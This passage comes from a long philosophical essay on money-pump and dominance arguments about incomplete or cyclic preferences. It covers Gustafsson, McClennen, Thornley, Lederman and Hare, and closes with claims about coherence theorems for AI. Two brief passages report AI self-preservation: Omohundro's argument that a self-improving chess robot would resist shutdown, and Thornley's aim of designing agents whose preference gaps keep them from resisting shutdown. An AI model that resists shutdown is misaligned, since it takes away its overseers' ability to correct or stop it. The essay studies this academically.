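| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives some loss on one side, it survives some loss on the other |

The owner can grant most of these assumptions. She doesn't want to pay for nothing, she can look ahead, and her preferential gap remains when either option is made a dollar worse. Separability is different. The argument relies on it first to attribute the fault in ending up with A⁻ to the first choice in the derivation of the rule, and again to support the claim that she might either accept or refuse the second and fourth offers in the new pump.

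If she took account of options she had refused, neither prediction would hold. She could not take B⁻ at the fourth offer, because she had turned down B. She could not pay two dollars at the second, because she had refused to pay one. Refusing the first offer could then lead only to the egg or the album, and she does not prefer A⁻ to either, so she would have no reason to pay.

Gustafsson recognizes that much depends on this. He suggests that, for someone who is certain she would keep the album, precaution seems strange because we suspect it would be irrational for her to depart from her own tie-breaking rule. He notes that this suspicion contradicts separability.

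### Six ways to stick to a plan

From 1985 onwards, the philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice, the best-known alternative to separability. A resolute coffee drinker could plan to refuse every offer in the upfront pump and stick to the plan, keeping her cup and her penny.

Gustafsson argues that resoluteness loses its appeal once someone says exactly how it works. He finds six versions in the literature and rejects all of them.

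| Version | Effect of adopting a plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | She follows it even if she prefers not to | Choosing against one's own preference is irrational |
| Revision | Her preferences change, so that she wants to follow it | If she must change her preferences to escape, the old ones still seem irrational |
| Constraint | She can no longer depart from it | People with plans are still able to depart from them |
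| Second-order | She has a further preference for steadfastness, which outweighs the others | That preference belongs among her overall preferences |
| Fine-grained | Sticking to it becomes part of the outcome she cares about | Having once made a plan is no reason to care about it |
| Conservative | She follows it unless she prefers not to | Where she has no preference, nothing makes departing from it irrational |

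The revision and constraint versions also change the problem. They let the coffee drinker alter her preferences or restrict her later choices at the start, an option that the original decision tree did not contain. An exploiter could attach a penalty to this option, large enough that she would not take it, and then pump her as before.

David Gauthier defended the counter-preferential version by arguing that an agent who carries out the plan still gets something better than she would have had without it. Gustafsson accepts that this may be a good reason to adopt a plan. But when the time comes to carry it out, the agent can no longer choose what she would have had without the plan. She can only carry it out or depart from it, and she prefers to depart from it.

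*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog essay on Gustafsson's book, objects that his case against resoluteness relies on separability, a principle that a resolute agent rejects. The essay also rejects separability, arguing that an agent chooses for its counterparts in branches that did not occur as well as for itself. This idea is part of updateless decision theory, which holds that an agent should follow the policy it would have been best to adopt before learning which branch it is in.

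The charge of circularity is fair against some of his six replies but not all. His answer to the conservative version assumes that past options have no weight. The objection to choosing against one's own preference relies on a weaker assumption, since someone could accept that past options may decide between options she can't rank and still think it absurd to turn down something she prefers.

### Which facts about the past can an outcome include?

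The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that it can be rational to take account of risks one has already borne. In his example, as Gustafsson reports it, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The coin favours Abigail. If only her remaining options mattered, the mother would be back where she started and should prefer to toss again. Instead, she sensibly gives the treat to Abigail, because Benjamin has had his chance.

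Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational but denies that she violates separability. Her preference for the coin shows that she cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one. Although the toss is over, it has changed the outcome of each choice the mother has now.

The coffee drinker could similarly argue that paying for a cup she could have had for free is, to her, a worse outcome than getting the same cup at the same price when it was never free. This is the fine-grained version of resoluteness. To exclude it, Gustafsson uses the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, under which two outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks that a mother may rationally care about fairness, but that nobody may rationally care, for its own sake, about having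 been money-pumped.

He admits that this departs from a purely formal theory of choice, but he follows Broome in thinking that some such limit is necessary, because otherwise any series of choices would count as rational if its outcomes were described finely enough. That is a good reason for a theorist to want a limit. But a critic who imposes one is telling the agent what she may care about, which is external criticism. If she minds paying for what she once had for free, her own preferences give her no reason to stop minding.

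The upfront pump makes this awkward for Gustafsson. Suppose the coffee drinker has an overriding preference not to be pumped. She foresees that she would take B after refusing to pay the penny, so at the first offer she compares A⁻ and being pumped with B and not being pumped. She therefore refuses and avoids being pumped. Gustafsson replies that she already knows she won't end up with A, so she should treat its loss as a cost that will be sunk. Yet under the Principle of Unexploitability, she is at fault for paying the penny because she could have kept A for free. Gustafsson therefore counts the loss of A when he judges her preferences but doesn't let her count it when she chooses. He can answer that her cyclic preferences are to blame for this too, but that would persuade her only if she already accepted his limit on what she may care about.

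### Cycles and gaps under the same policy

The egg's owner does not need these finer outcomes. If both women follow Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down, we can compare the last offer each would face after refusing all the others.

| | Coffee drinker, upfront pump | Owner of the egg, precaution pump |
|---|---|---|
| She has turned down | A⁻, B | A⁻, A⁻⁻, B |
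| She can still have | A, C | A, B⁻ |
| The policy forbids | C, since she prefers B | B⁻, since she prefers B |
| So she keeps | A, although she prefers C | A, which she does not disprefer to B⁻ |

The policy protects the coffee drinker as well as the owner. If she expects to keep A at the end, she will refuse B at the second offer, because she prefers A to B, and she will refuse to pay the penny at the first offer. But the policy protects her only if, at the third offer, she would take the less preferred of the two available cups because of a cup that is no longer available. She would then be following the counter-preferential version of resoluteness.

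The owner only ever has to follow the conservative version of the policy, which Rabinowicz described in 1995. It settles a choice when her preferences do not, and Thornley proved that it never conflicts with them as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she looks ahead. She can also defend her result at the start, because she prefers none of her other possible results to the free egg, whereas the coffee drinker, who also finishes with A, preferred C all along.

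For this reason, the two pumps need different principles. At each of the upfront pump's three offers, the coffee drinker strictly prefers one of the results she expects to the other, so that pump needs only the claim that someone choosing between two remaining results should not take the one she disprefers. The precaution pump also needs the claim that when she has no preference between them, her past can't determine which she should choose. One can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second. Someone who does so can still use the upfront pump against cycles, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz intended, but has no forcing pump against the owner's gap. The first claim is also much easier to use to criticize an agent by her own lights, since she herself ranks C above A.

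McClennen would reject even the first claim, and the coffee drinker may too. She can argue that never being exploited is worth refusing one attractive cup, but not that the refusal itself follows her preferences.

Gustafsson's remaining objection is that the owner could depart from her policy without being irrational. At the fourth offer, he points out, her only reason for not planning to get B⁻ was that she could have had B, and that reason no longer applies. She can agree and still follow the policy. As he notes, the conservative version conflicts with separability only if it is a requirement of rationality. If she merely follows it out of habit, separability allows every choice she makes, and she still never pays a dollar for her own egg.

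According to his derivation, she should still pay at the first offer, because the rule of precaution depends on what she could do without being irrational, not on what she knows she will do. She would then be spending a dollar to avoid a mistake that she is certain not to make. Following the critic's rule would leave her with A⁻, which she disprefers to the egg she could otherwise keep.

Whether a policy is required or merely available matters especially for predictions. *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley's essay on such arguments, separates the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. A money pump for Completeness supports the second claim only on the assumption that those agents will not follow a policy like Thornley's. He calls this assumption crucial and probably false.

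### Does remembering fill in the gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that the members of a divided committee would contract to complete its preferences. They think the Caprice Rule does the same thing more slowly. Each time the agent chooses between options it doesn't rank, it in effect adds a preference and whatever follows from it. After trading the egg for the album, the owner will refuse A⁻ as if she preferred the album. On this view, an agent that follows the rule doesn't mind completing its preferences by contract because it expects to complete them anyway.

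If they are right, Gustafsson's objection to the revision version of resoluteness seems to apply. He says that if gaps have to become preferences before the agent is safe, the gaps were irrational.

Turning down one option may close only part of a gap. The owner's two ways of weighing the egg against the album differ by $500 in each direction, so she has a gap between the album and the egg with any sum under $500 added or taken away. Once she gives up the plain egg for the album, the policy forbids her to accept the egg minus any amount. But she may still choose freely between the album and the plain egg, or between the album and the egg with $1 or $400 added, so half of the gap remains. To act as if she ranked the album above almost every egg in this range, she would have to turn down something like the egg with $499 added.

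In reply to the charge, Thornley accepts that an agent following his policy would come to act as if its preferences were complete, but only after turning down a sufficiently wide range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. Petersen's results limit this process further. In a known tree without chance, remembering past options fills none of the gaps in the agent's preferences, and under the assumptions of his theorem about unforeseen offers, such offers can't fill all of them.

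Wentworth, who distrusts small decision trees, suspects that these replies rely on most trades having no chance of occurring. Petersen answers that his proofs assume nothing about a tree's size or complexity. The proofs do assume that some tree represents the problem as the agent sees it, and that the agent applies Petersen's rule to the whole tree. Both assumptions are demanding for any real agent in a large world, whether or not its preferences are complete.

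Even if only behaviour matters, so that an agent who acts as if it had a complete ranking has one for all practical purposes, this does not show that the owner did badly while her preferences had gaps. Remembering what she refused may fill in those gaps bit by bit, but it does so without leading her to anything she disprefers to what she could have had. Which ranking her behaviour comes to fit depends on which offers arrive first and how she happens to settle them, so two people with exactly the same gaps could end up acting on opposite rankings, and neither ranking would explain their first choices. The charge may still be a good reason to predict complete preferences in the long run.

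Thornley concedes that an agent with a gap between x and y has no reason to resist acquiring a preference for x, since choosing x would not go against anything it now prefers, whereas an agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist any change that would reverse this preference, since it would later choose y. He regards this as a serious limitation, because he hopes to use gaps to design artificial agents that do not resist being shut down, and such agents might let the gaps be filled in. He mentions an argument by Timothy L. Williamson that filling in a gap would often lead an agent to make other choices that look bad by its current preferences, but says that a short version of it did not convince him.

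## What does dominance reasoning show when outcomes are uncertain?

In a money pump, the agent receives offers over time, so she can look ahead, stick to a plan or remember what she turned down. None of this would help her if a critic could fault a single choice between gambles. A gamble assigns an outcome to each state of the world, such as each way a coin might land. Statewise dominance is the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it gives her an outcome she prefers in every state. To apply this principle, she doesn't need to know how likely the states are, provided her choice doesn't affect which one occurs.

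### Three cups and a die

Suppose the coffee drinker with cyclic preferences (A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A) chooses one of three gambles. A waiter then rolls a die to decide which cup she gets.

| Gamble | Die lands 1 or 2 | Die lands 3 or 4 | Die lands 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

However the die lands, she prefers the cup she gets from G₁ to the one she would get from G₂. She gets A instead of B, B instead of C, or C instead of A. G₂ is likewise better than G₃ in every state, and G₃ is better than G₁. Whichever gamble she chooses, another was certain to give her a cup she prefers.

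So far the critic has only derived a cycle among the gambles from the agent's cycle among the cups, where she already had no maximal option. But each gamble gives her a one-third chance of each cup, so all three gambles have the same prospect. If she values gambles only for their prospects, she is indifferent between them. Fishburn's SSB theory implies this indifference, because each gamble is the even lottery m and φ(m, m) = 0. She therefore can't both follow statewise dominance and rank gambles by their prospects alone.

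Now suppose she holds G₂ and the waiter offers her G₁ for a penny. If she would pay a penny for any cup she prefers to the one she has, statewise dominance requires her to accept. She then has the same chance of getting each cup as before, but a penny less. This looks like a money pump with a single offer, which she can't escape by foresight or resolve.

She can reply that she did get something for her penny, because however the die lands, she prefers the cup she gets, even after paying, to the one she would have had. To call the penny wasted, the critic must add that only a gamble's prospect matters. If she accepts this, she will decline the offer and keep her penny. The critic might then object that she is certain to get a cup she likes less than the one she turned down, but that objection compares the gambles state by state, which the critic's added premise rules out.

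### Turning ties into a cycle

Mongin reports that in 2010 Gustafsson used the three gambles to produce a cycle from preferences like those of the coffee drinker who cares only about taste (A ~ B, B ~ C and C ≻ A). Gustafsson relied on a stronger form of statewise dominance, which also applies when the agent is indifferent in some states. Under this principle, the agent should prefer one gamble to another if its outcome is at least as preferred in every state and strictly preferred in at least one state with positive probability.

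She is indifferent between what G₁ and G₂ give her on a roll of 1 to 4, since the choice is between A and B or between B and C. On a 5 or 6, G₁ gives her C and G₂ gives her A, and she prefers C, so she should prefer G₁ to G₂. For the same reason, she should prefer G₂ to G₃, because she would get C instead of A on a 3 or 4, and G₃ to G₁, because she would get C instead of A on a 1 or 2. These strict preferences form a cycle, so a critic can use the ordinary money pumps against her.

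The device works on any agent whose preferences are complete but violate Transitivity, since she always has three options where X ≿ Y, Y ≿ Z and Z ≻ X. It does not work on an agent who prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. In each pair of gambles, she would have to compare A with C in some state, so neither gamble would dominate the other.

Schumm's earlier argument, from 1987, used nine objects that differ in three respects, with the agent's preferences intransitive in the same way in each respect. Hansson objected in 1993 that the argument applies to few agents. Gustafsson used states instead of respects, so he needed only one intransitive pattern of preferences, as long as it stays the same whichever state occurs.

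Mongin accepts the stronger dominance principle for this purpose, although he notes that only the original version is universally endorsed. Repeatedly applying the stronger principle rules out very natural solutions in some games, but that problem doesn't arise for the coffee drinker, who has no opponent. Mongin raises two other objections.

The milder one concerns probabilities. The argument works only if the agent believes that every state has some chance of occurring, whatever the theorist stipulates. Suppose the drinker is certain that the die won't land on 1 or 2. She still prefers G₁ to G₂ and G₂ to G₃, but she is indifferent between G₃ and G₁, because G₃ was better only in the state she has ruled out. Her preferences between the gambles remain intransitive but no longer form a strict cycle. The critic can look for another randomizing device that she considers fair, and it would be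 odd if she thought none was.

Mongin's deeper objection is that an agent may value the same thing differently in different states. He imagines a rock climber who doesn't know how fit she will be in a year. She will find Mont Blanc (4,810 m), Monte Rosa (4,633 m) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 m) equally dull if her fitness is excellent and equally horrendous if it is mediocre. If it is fair, she will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between Monte Rosa and each of the others, because she can't tell apart climbs of similar height. If her fitness determines which mountain each of the three gambles gives her, the gambles can differ in value for her only when her fitness is fair, so she has one strict preference among them rather than the three needed for a cycle.

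A critic might let a coloured wheel, instead of her fitness, determine the outcomes of the gambles. Mongin replies that she would still be uncertain about her fitness, so there would be nine states, one for each combination of colour and fitness, and she would have no definite preferences given only a colour. In his own example, though, the nine states are enough to restore the cycle. For any two of the gambles, there is a single colour for which one of them gives her Mont Blanc and the other gives her Gran Paradiso. She prefers Mont Blanc if that colour comes up and her fitness is fair, and she is indifferent in the other eight states, so the stronger principle applies.

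The objection does work for a climber who wants the higher mountain when fit and the lower one when unfit. On the same colour, she would prefer one gamble if fit and the other if unfit, so neither would dominate. Mongin is therefore right that the argument is valid but limited in scope, although it covers more agents than his example suggests. The argument covers the coffee drinker because her taste in sugar doesn't depend on a die. She can still avoid the cycle by ranking gambles only by their prospects, as the drinker with cyclic preferences could.

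### The sweetened box

Suppose a critic offers the owner of the Fabergé egg three similar gambles, with the egg (A), the egg less a dollar (A⁻) and the album (B) in place of the cups: (A, A⁻, B), (A⁻, B, A) and (B, A, A⁻). The first is better than the second in one state, where she gets A instead of A⁻, and in the other two states she has a gap between the outcomes. If dominance required only that a gamble be better in some state and worse in none, she would have to prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, warn against this formulation and credit the point to MacAskill (2013). To dominate another gamble, a gamble must have an outcome at least as preferred as the other's in every state, and none of these three meets that condition against either of the others.

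Hare's *Take the sugar* describes a more interesting problem caused by gaps in preferences. Suppose a coin toss determined which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and the owner doesn't know the result. Someone then adds a dollar to one of the boxes, and she must choose between them.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | A | B |
| Sweetened box | B⁺ | A⁺ |

As prospects, the plain box offers an even chance of the egg or the album, and the sweetened box offers the same chances plus a certain dollar. But if she compares the boxes state by state, she has a preferential gap between A and B⁺ if the coin landed heads, and between B and A⁺ if it landed tails.

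Hare works out a rule for each way of comparing them. He cautiously sides with prospectism, which *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* summarises as roughly requiring an agent to choose the option with the best prospects. The owner's two ways of weighing the items, which put the egg $500 ahead of the album or $500 behind it, show the rule's appeal. If we count the album as zero, the plain box is worth an average of $250 on the first weighing and −$250 on the second, while the sweetened box is worth $251 and −$249. Both weighings favour the sweetened box, even though they disagree about which item is better.

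One argument compares the boxes state by state. If the owner looked inside, she would find either the egg in one box and the album with a dollar in the other, or the album in one and the egg with a dollar in the other. She would not prefer the sweetened box in either case. She already knows this, so it seems strange for her to insist on the sweetened box before looking. The argument relies on Statewise Negative Dominance, the principle that if an agent does not prefer gamble X's outcome to gamble Y's in any state, she does not prefer X to Y. Hare calls a similar principle Recognition.

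Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, reject prospectism because it conflicts with Competitiveness, a weakened dominance principle. They think that preference gaps are ubiquitous in ordinary life, that decision theory should advise people who have them, and that any theory that does so must satisfy Competitiveness. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* argues that the existing arguments against violating such a principle are too hasty, but that prospectism faces worse problems.

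According to Tarsney and colleagues, Ralf Bader (2018) emphasises that Statewise Negative Dominance conflicts with stochastic dominance, which is more widely accepted. Roughly, one gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as great a chance of something at least as preferred as that outcome, and for some outcome a greater chance. The sweetened box stochastically dominates the plain one.

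We can derive this preference from statewise dominance. If the sweetened box held A⁺ on heads and B⁺ on tails, it would be better than the plain box in both states, so the owner should prefer it. Swapping its contents between heads and tails gives the actual sweetened box and leaves her chances unchanged, so she should be indifferent to the swap if she doesn't care about the coin itself. By transitivity, she should then prefer the actual sweetened box to the plain one. To reject this conclusion, she has to say that it matters which side of the coin gives her the egg, even though she doesn't care about coins.

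Jeffrey Russell has shown that the rough definition of stochastic dominance needs repair when there are gaps. Suppose someone has a gap between two apples and two oranges, prefers both together to either, and prefers either to nothing. One gamble gives her a 70 per cent chance of both and otherwise nothing. The other gives her a one-third chance each of two apples, two oranges or both. The first gives her a greater chance of something at least as good as two apples (70 per cent against 67), of something at least as good as two oranges (also 70 against 67), and of both (70 against 33). It therefore dominates by the rough definition, even though it carries a 30 per cent chance of nothing, which is worse than any outcome of the other gamble.

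*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) adopts the corrected definition. We divide each gamble into slices of probability and pair each slice of one with an equally probable slice of the other. The first gamble dominates the second if, under some pairing, its outcome is at least as preferred in every pair and strictly preferred in at least one. No such pairing exists for the apples and oranges, because getting nothing is not at least as preferred as any outcome available to pair with it. For the boxes, we pair the egg with the sweetened egg and the album with the sweetened album, so the sweetened box still dominates.

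### Preferring a gamble but none of its prizes

People who accept stochastic dominance have to reject Statewise Negative Dominance, but they can keep a weaker principle, Lederman's Negative Dominance. It requires that if an agent prefers gamble X to gamble Y, she prefers some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y, even if the two occur in different states. The owner of the egg satisfies it when she takes the sweetened box, because it might contain A⁺, which she prefers to A, a possible content of the plain box. For complete preferences, the principle amounts to the undisputed claim that if every possible outcome of Y is at least as preferred as every possible outcome of X, then Y is at least as preferred as X.

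In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) tests the principle on Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and would like more of each. She has a preferential gap between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Within this range, she values each extra marble or matchstick as much as the last one of its kind. She neither seeks nor avoids risk. In the Hard Game, a coin flip determines which of the two trades she makes.

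On average, the game gives her one more marble and one more matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a certain gift. This suggests that she should prefer to play, but she doesn't prefer either prize to what she has. Lederman imagines letting her choose either trade or keep what she has, and she can't decide. If someone then withdrew that offer and proposed to choose a trade for her by tossing a coin, he thinks it would be bizarre for her to find the decision suddenly clear, since she doesn't care about coin tosses as such. He also thinks the average ignores an important difference between games. A game that gave her four of each item on heads and took two of each on tails would have the same average, but in the Hard Game she can gain one item only by losing some of the other.

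This does not settle the matter against averages, because Lederman shows that much weaker assumptions lead Mira back to the Hard Game. One is that she is indifferent between a gamble and its average when only one kind of item is at stake, which is close to what it means to value the items evenly and be neutral about risk. Another is Independence, which lets us mix gambles or replace part of one without changing the direction of a preference. In the table, (4, −2) means she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles. The prizes listed for each gamble are equally likely.

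| Gamble | Prizes | Compared with what she has |
|---|---|---|
| Only matchsticks at stake | (4, 0), (−4, 0) | indifferent |
| Only marbles at stake | (0, 4), (0, −4) | indifferent |
| Even mixture of the two | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | indifferent, by Independence |
| The mixture with two prizes improved | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | preferred, by Independence |
| The Hard Game | (4, −2), (−2, 4) | preferred |

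The last step is to regroup the four prizes in the improved mixture. (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in marbles, so she is indifferent between an even chance of the two and their average, (4, −2). Likewise, (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks and average (−2, 4). By Independence, the improved mixture is as good to her as the Hard Game. She must therefore prefer the Hard Game to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

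Mira can't avoid the conflict by disliking risk or by valuing each extra marble a little less, because Lederman derives similar results from weaker assumptions that allow for both. His argument requires gaps in her preferences in both directions, for marbles traded against matchsticks and for the reverse. A defender of gaps could deny that anyone can have both kinds of gap, but someone who treats the two items alike would have no reason to be torn by one trade and not the other.

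She could instead give up Negative Dominance, which is a natural move for someone who represents her preferences by a set of utility functions. Suppose a marble is worth three matchsticks on one of her two utility functions, and a matchstick is worth three marbles on the other. If we count the less valuable item as 1 each time, one prize in the Hard Game is worth 10 and the other −2, but which prize is worth 10 depends on the function. The game is worth an average of 4 on both functions, so both favour playing. This answers the charge that her preference for playing would be baseless. The chance of gaining 10 outweighs the risk of losing 2 on either function, even though she has no settled view of which prize is an improvement.

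Lederman explores giving up Independence instead. He proves that an agent can consistently satisfy Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance while also valuing a gamble at its average whenever she can rank all its prizes against each other. Mira can then lack a preference about the Hard Game. But she may be indifferent between what she has and each of two gambles without being indifferent between what she has and an even mixture of them. People often explain violations of Independence by a desire for security, such as being sure of at least a modest prize. Lederman can't see how that would work here, so these violations need a new justification. He leaves open whether a single idea could support all the principles he combines.

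### Two people and one coin

*Share the Sugar*, whose title refers to Hare's boxes, considers gambles that affect two people. Suppose an artist's life (a) and a banker's life (b) are incomparable in value, and that a slightly better artist's life (a⁺) is still incomparable to the banker's. A coin toss will decide how two people's lives go.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | first person a, second person b | first person b, second person a |
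| Lottery 2 | first person a⁺, second person a | both people b |

Tarsney and colleagues rely on two main principles in the paper they later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. Under Negative Dominance, applied to value, one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Under Personal Good, one lottery is better than another if each person is equally likely to exist under both, and the first gives some people a stochastically dominant prospect and everyone else an equally good one.

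Lottery 1 gives each person an even chance of living as an artist or a banker. Lottery 2 gives them the same chances but makes the first person's possible life as an artist slightly better, so it is better by Personal Good. By Negative Dominance, however, Lottery 2 isn't better, because each of its outcomes is incomparable to each outcome of Lottery 1. Apart from the small improvement, they differ in whether someone is an artist or a banker.

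The argument also assumes that two outcomes are incomparable if they differ only in which of two incomparable lives one person has. It further assumes that the outcomes remain incomparable after some small improvement or worsening, which is close to what incomparability means. If these assumptions hold, anyone who accepts both main principles must deny that any two lives are incomparable. The same reasoning applies when the two people are replaced by groups, so it is also a problem for views on which, for example, some trade-offs between total welfare and equality have no determinate answer.

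A defender of gaps could reject Personal Good, as some egalitarians already do. Suppose a coin toss settles each of two lotteries. In the first, two people both get a good life on heads and both get a poor one on tails. In the second, one person always gets a slightly better good life and the other gets the poor one, and the coin decides who gets which. Both people have better prospects under the second lottery, but only the first guarantees equality. One might also doubt that a lottery can be good for anyone, since nobody benefits from how her life might have gone. But Tarsney and colleagues see no special connection between these doubts and gaps. They think a defender of gaps would more naturally reject Negative Dominance, especially if she thinks of a gap as indeterminacy between several complete rankings, as in the two ways of weighing marbles against matchsticks.

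They also give reasons for caution about their own argument. It seems backwards for principles about lotteries to settle how an artist's life compares with a banker's. And the two principles can conflict even without gaps when there is no limit to how many people may exist. One example is a lottery that creates one person, or three, or seven, and so on, with each number two-thirds as likely as the one before. The newest group always has one more member than all the earlier groups together. Suppose the newest group has bad lives and everyone else has lives that are as good as those are bad. Each person who exists then has a two-thirds chance of a good life, yet bad lives always outnumber good ones by one. Swapping the good and bad lives makes everyone's prospects worse, but good lives then always outnumber bad ones. Personal Good favours the first lottery, although every possible outcome of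 the second is better on total welfare. At least one of the two principles must therefore have exceptions.

The conclusion is also about what is better, not what anyone prefers. A person with incomplete preferences need not want whatever gives everyone better prospects, and if she doesn't, an internal critic can't use Personal Good to criticize her.

### Which principles come from the agent's preferences?

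Preferences between outcomes don't by themselves rank gambles, because two people can agree about every outcome and still disagree about risk. Even statewise dominance is therefore an extra assumption, but a weak one, since an agent who violates it knows in advance that she will end up with something she disprefers to what she could have had. The owner of the egg can always obey it when choosing from a finite menu of gambles, as long as her preferences are transitive. Statewise dominance then can't form a cycle, so at least one gamble on the menu is not dominated by any other. The coffee drinker's preferences are cyclic, and each of her three gambles is dominated by another.

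Stochastic dominance adds that it doesn't matter which state brings about which outcome. The owner of the egg can accept this along with statewise dominance, and it may simply describe what she cares about. Neither version of the coffee drinker can accept it. If we take two copies of the even lottery m and pair A in the first with B in the second, B with C, and C with A, the drinker with a cycle prefers the first copy's cup in every pair. By the corrected definition, m dominates itself. The same holds for the drinker who cares only about taste, since she is indifferent in two of the pairs and prefers C to A in the third. No one can strictly prefer a lottery to itself, so each drinker has to reject stochastic dominance in this form. A critic can show either drinker that her preferences don't fit the principle, but this doesn't show that she values her chances in the way the principle requires.

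Statewise Negative Dominance and Negative Dominance forbid preferences between gambles instead of requiring them. But if Mira has no preference between two outcomes, it doesn't follow that she must have none between gambles over them. The Hard Game would give her one of two prizes, and she has no preference between what she has and either prize. So whether she violates Negative Dominance by insisting on playing or violates Independence and declines, a critic can't point to anything she preferred and failed to get.

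## Is there a theorem that only expected-utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies?

So far the critics have needed contested premises, such as separability, to show that an agent's preferences lead to losses. Some writers on artificial intelligence go further and claim that established theorems already prove that any agent whose behaviour doesn't fit expected utility theory must be needlessly giving up something it values. They use this claim to predict what powerful AI systems will be like.

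### The claim about artificial agents

The claim seems to go back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) argued that self-improving systems converge on an architecture that arises from John von Neumann's work in economics. Omohundro gave a short version of the argument in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk. He said that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility, or others can exploit it, making it lose resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values". For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles.

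Competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they have found. But Omohundro argued that a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness, remove those that did not take too many resources to fix, and end up as a rational economic agent. He thought that even a chess-playing robot of this kind would resist shutdown, because it can't play chess when it is off.

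Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, presents the claim as the shared lesson of a large family of "coherence theorems" in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He writes that failing to look like an expected-utility maximiser "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". In one example, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than if she had never traded. As long as she wants apples, she did badly, however she compares apples with oranges.

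For choices under risk, Yudkowsky adapts the Allais Paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss beforehand leaves the player with nothing half the time. Someone with both preferences therefore violates Independence. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects the gamble and starts at the $1 million setting. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million setting. If she wins the toss, she pays another penny to move it back.

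Like the standard pump against the coffee drinker, this one works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If the player knows she would move the switch back, she won't pay the first penny, so she loses no money, but she misses the gamble she preferred at the start. In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls his examples intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and says that the real argument, as far as he understands it, is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

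### What the theorems assume and prove

Thornley checked the results that people cite for the claim, and concluded in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of them establishes it.

| Result | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences over lotteries satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity | A utility function represents the preferences |
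| Savage's theorem | Preferences over acts, whose results depend on the state of the world, satisfy a similar set of axioms | A utility function and a set of probabilities together represent the preferences |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Preferences satisfy another such set of axioms | Utilities and probabilities again represent them |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms | They have the structure of probabilities |
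| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or change by a rule other than conditionalisation (the standard rule for learning from evidence) | Someone can offer the agent bets that are certain to lose it money |
| Complete class theorem | The agent already has a utility for every outcome | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities |

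By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a utility function represents an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms. The egg's owner violates Completeness, so no utility function represents her preferences. But the theorem is not about trades, losses or dominated plans, so we can't infer from it that she will do badly. Savage's theorem has the same limitation, though it derives the agent's probabilities from her preferences instead of taking them as given.

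Dutch book arguments do involve a sure loss. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a market-maker sets prices at which she will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if some event happens. If the tickets are on the weather, she might set a price of 60 cents for a ticket on rain, 70 cents for a ticket on wind that is refunded if it stays dry, and 20 cents for a ticket on rain and wind together. By the laws of probability, the last price should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. A customer sells her ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third. She loses $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, with or without wind.

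The market-maker's mistake is in her degrees of belief. Someone can have perfectly consistent degrees of belief and still have circular preferences among three cups of coffee, or a preferential gap between an egg and an album. The example also assumes that she will buy and sell each ticket at the same price. Yudkowsky admits that no sensible bookmaker would do this, and treats it as shorthand for a longer story. Someone who would buy the rain ticket for 40 cents or less, sell it for 60 cents or more, and do neither in between has something like a preferential gap about the bet. Requiring her to set a single price therefore imposes a form of Completeness.

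### Three policies and two states

Wald's theorem is the most relevant, because it does concern dominated policies. A policy specifies what the agent will do for each observation it might make. In Wald's sense, one policy dominates another if it does better in at least one state of the world and does worse in no state.

Suppose a stallholder must decide tonight what to sell tomorrow. The numbers are her utilities.

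| Policy | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Sell umbrellas | 10 | 0 |
| Sell ice cream | 0 | 10 |
| Sell newspapers | 4 | 4 |

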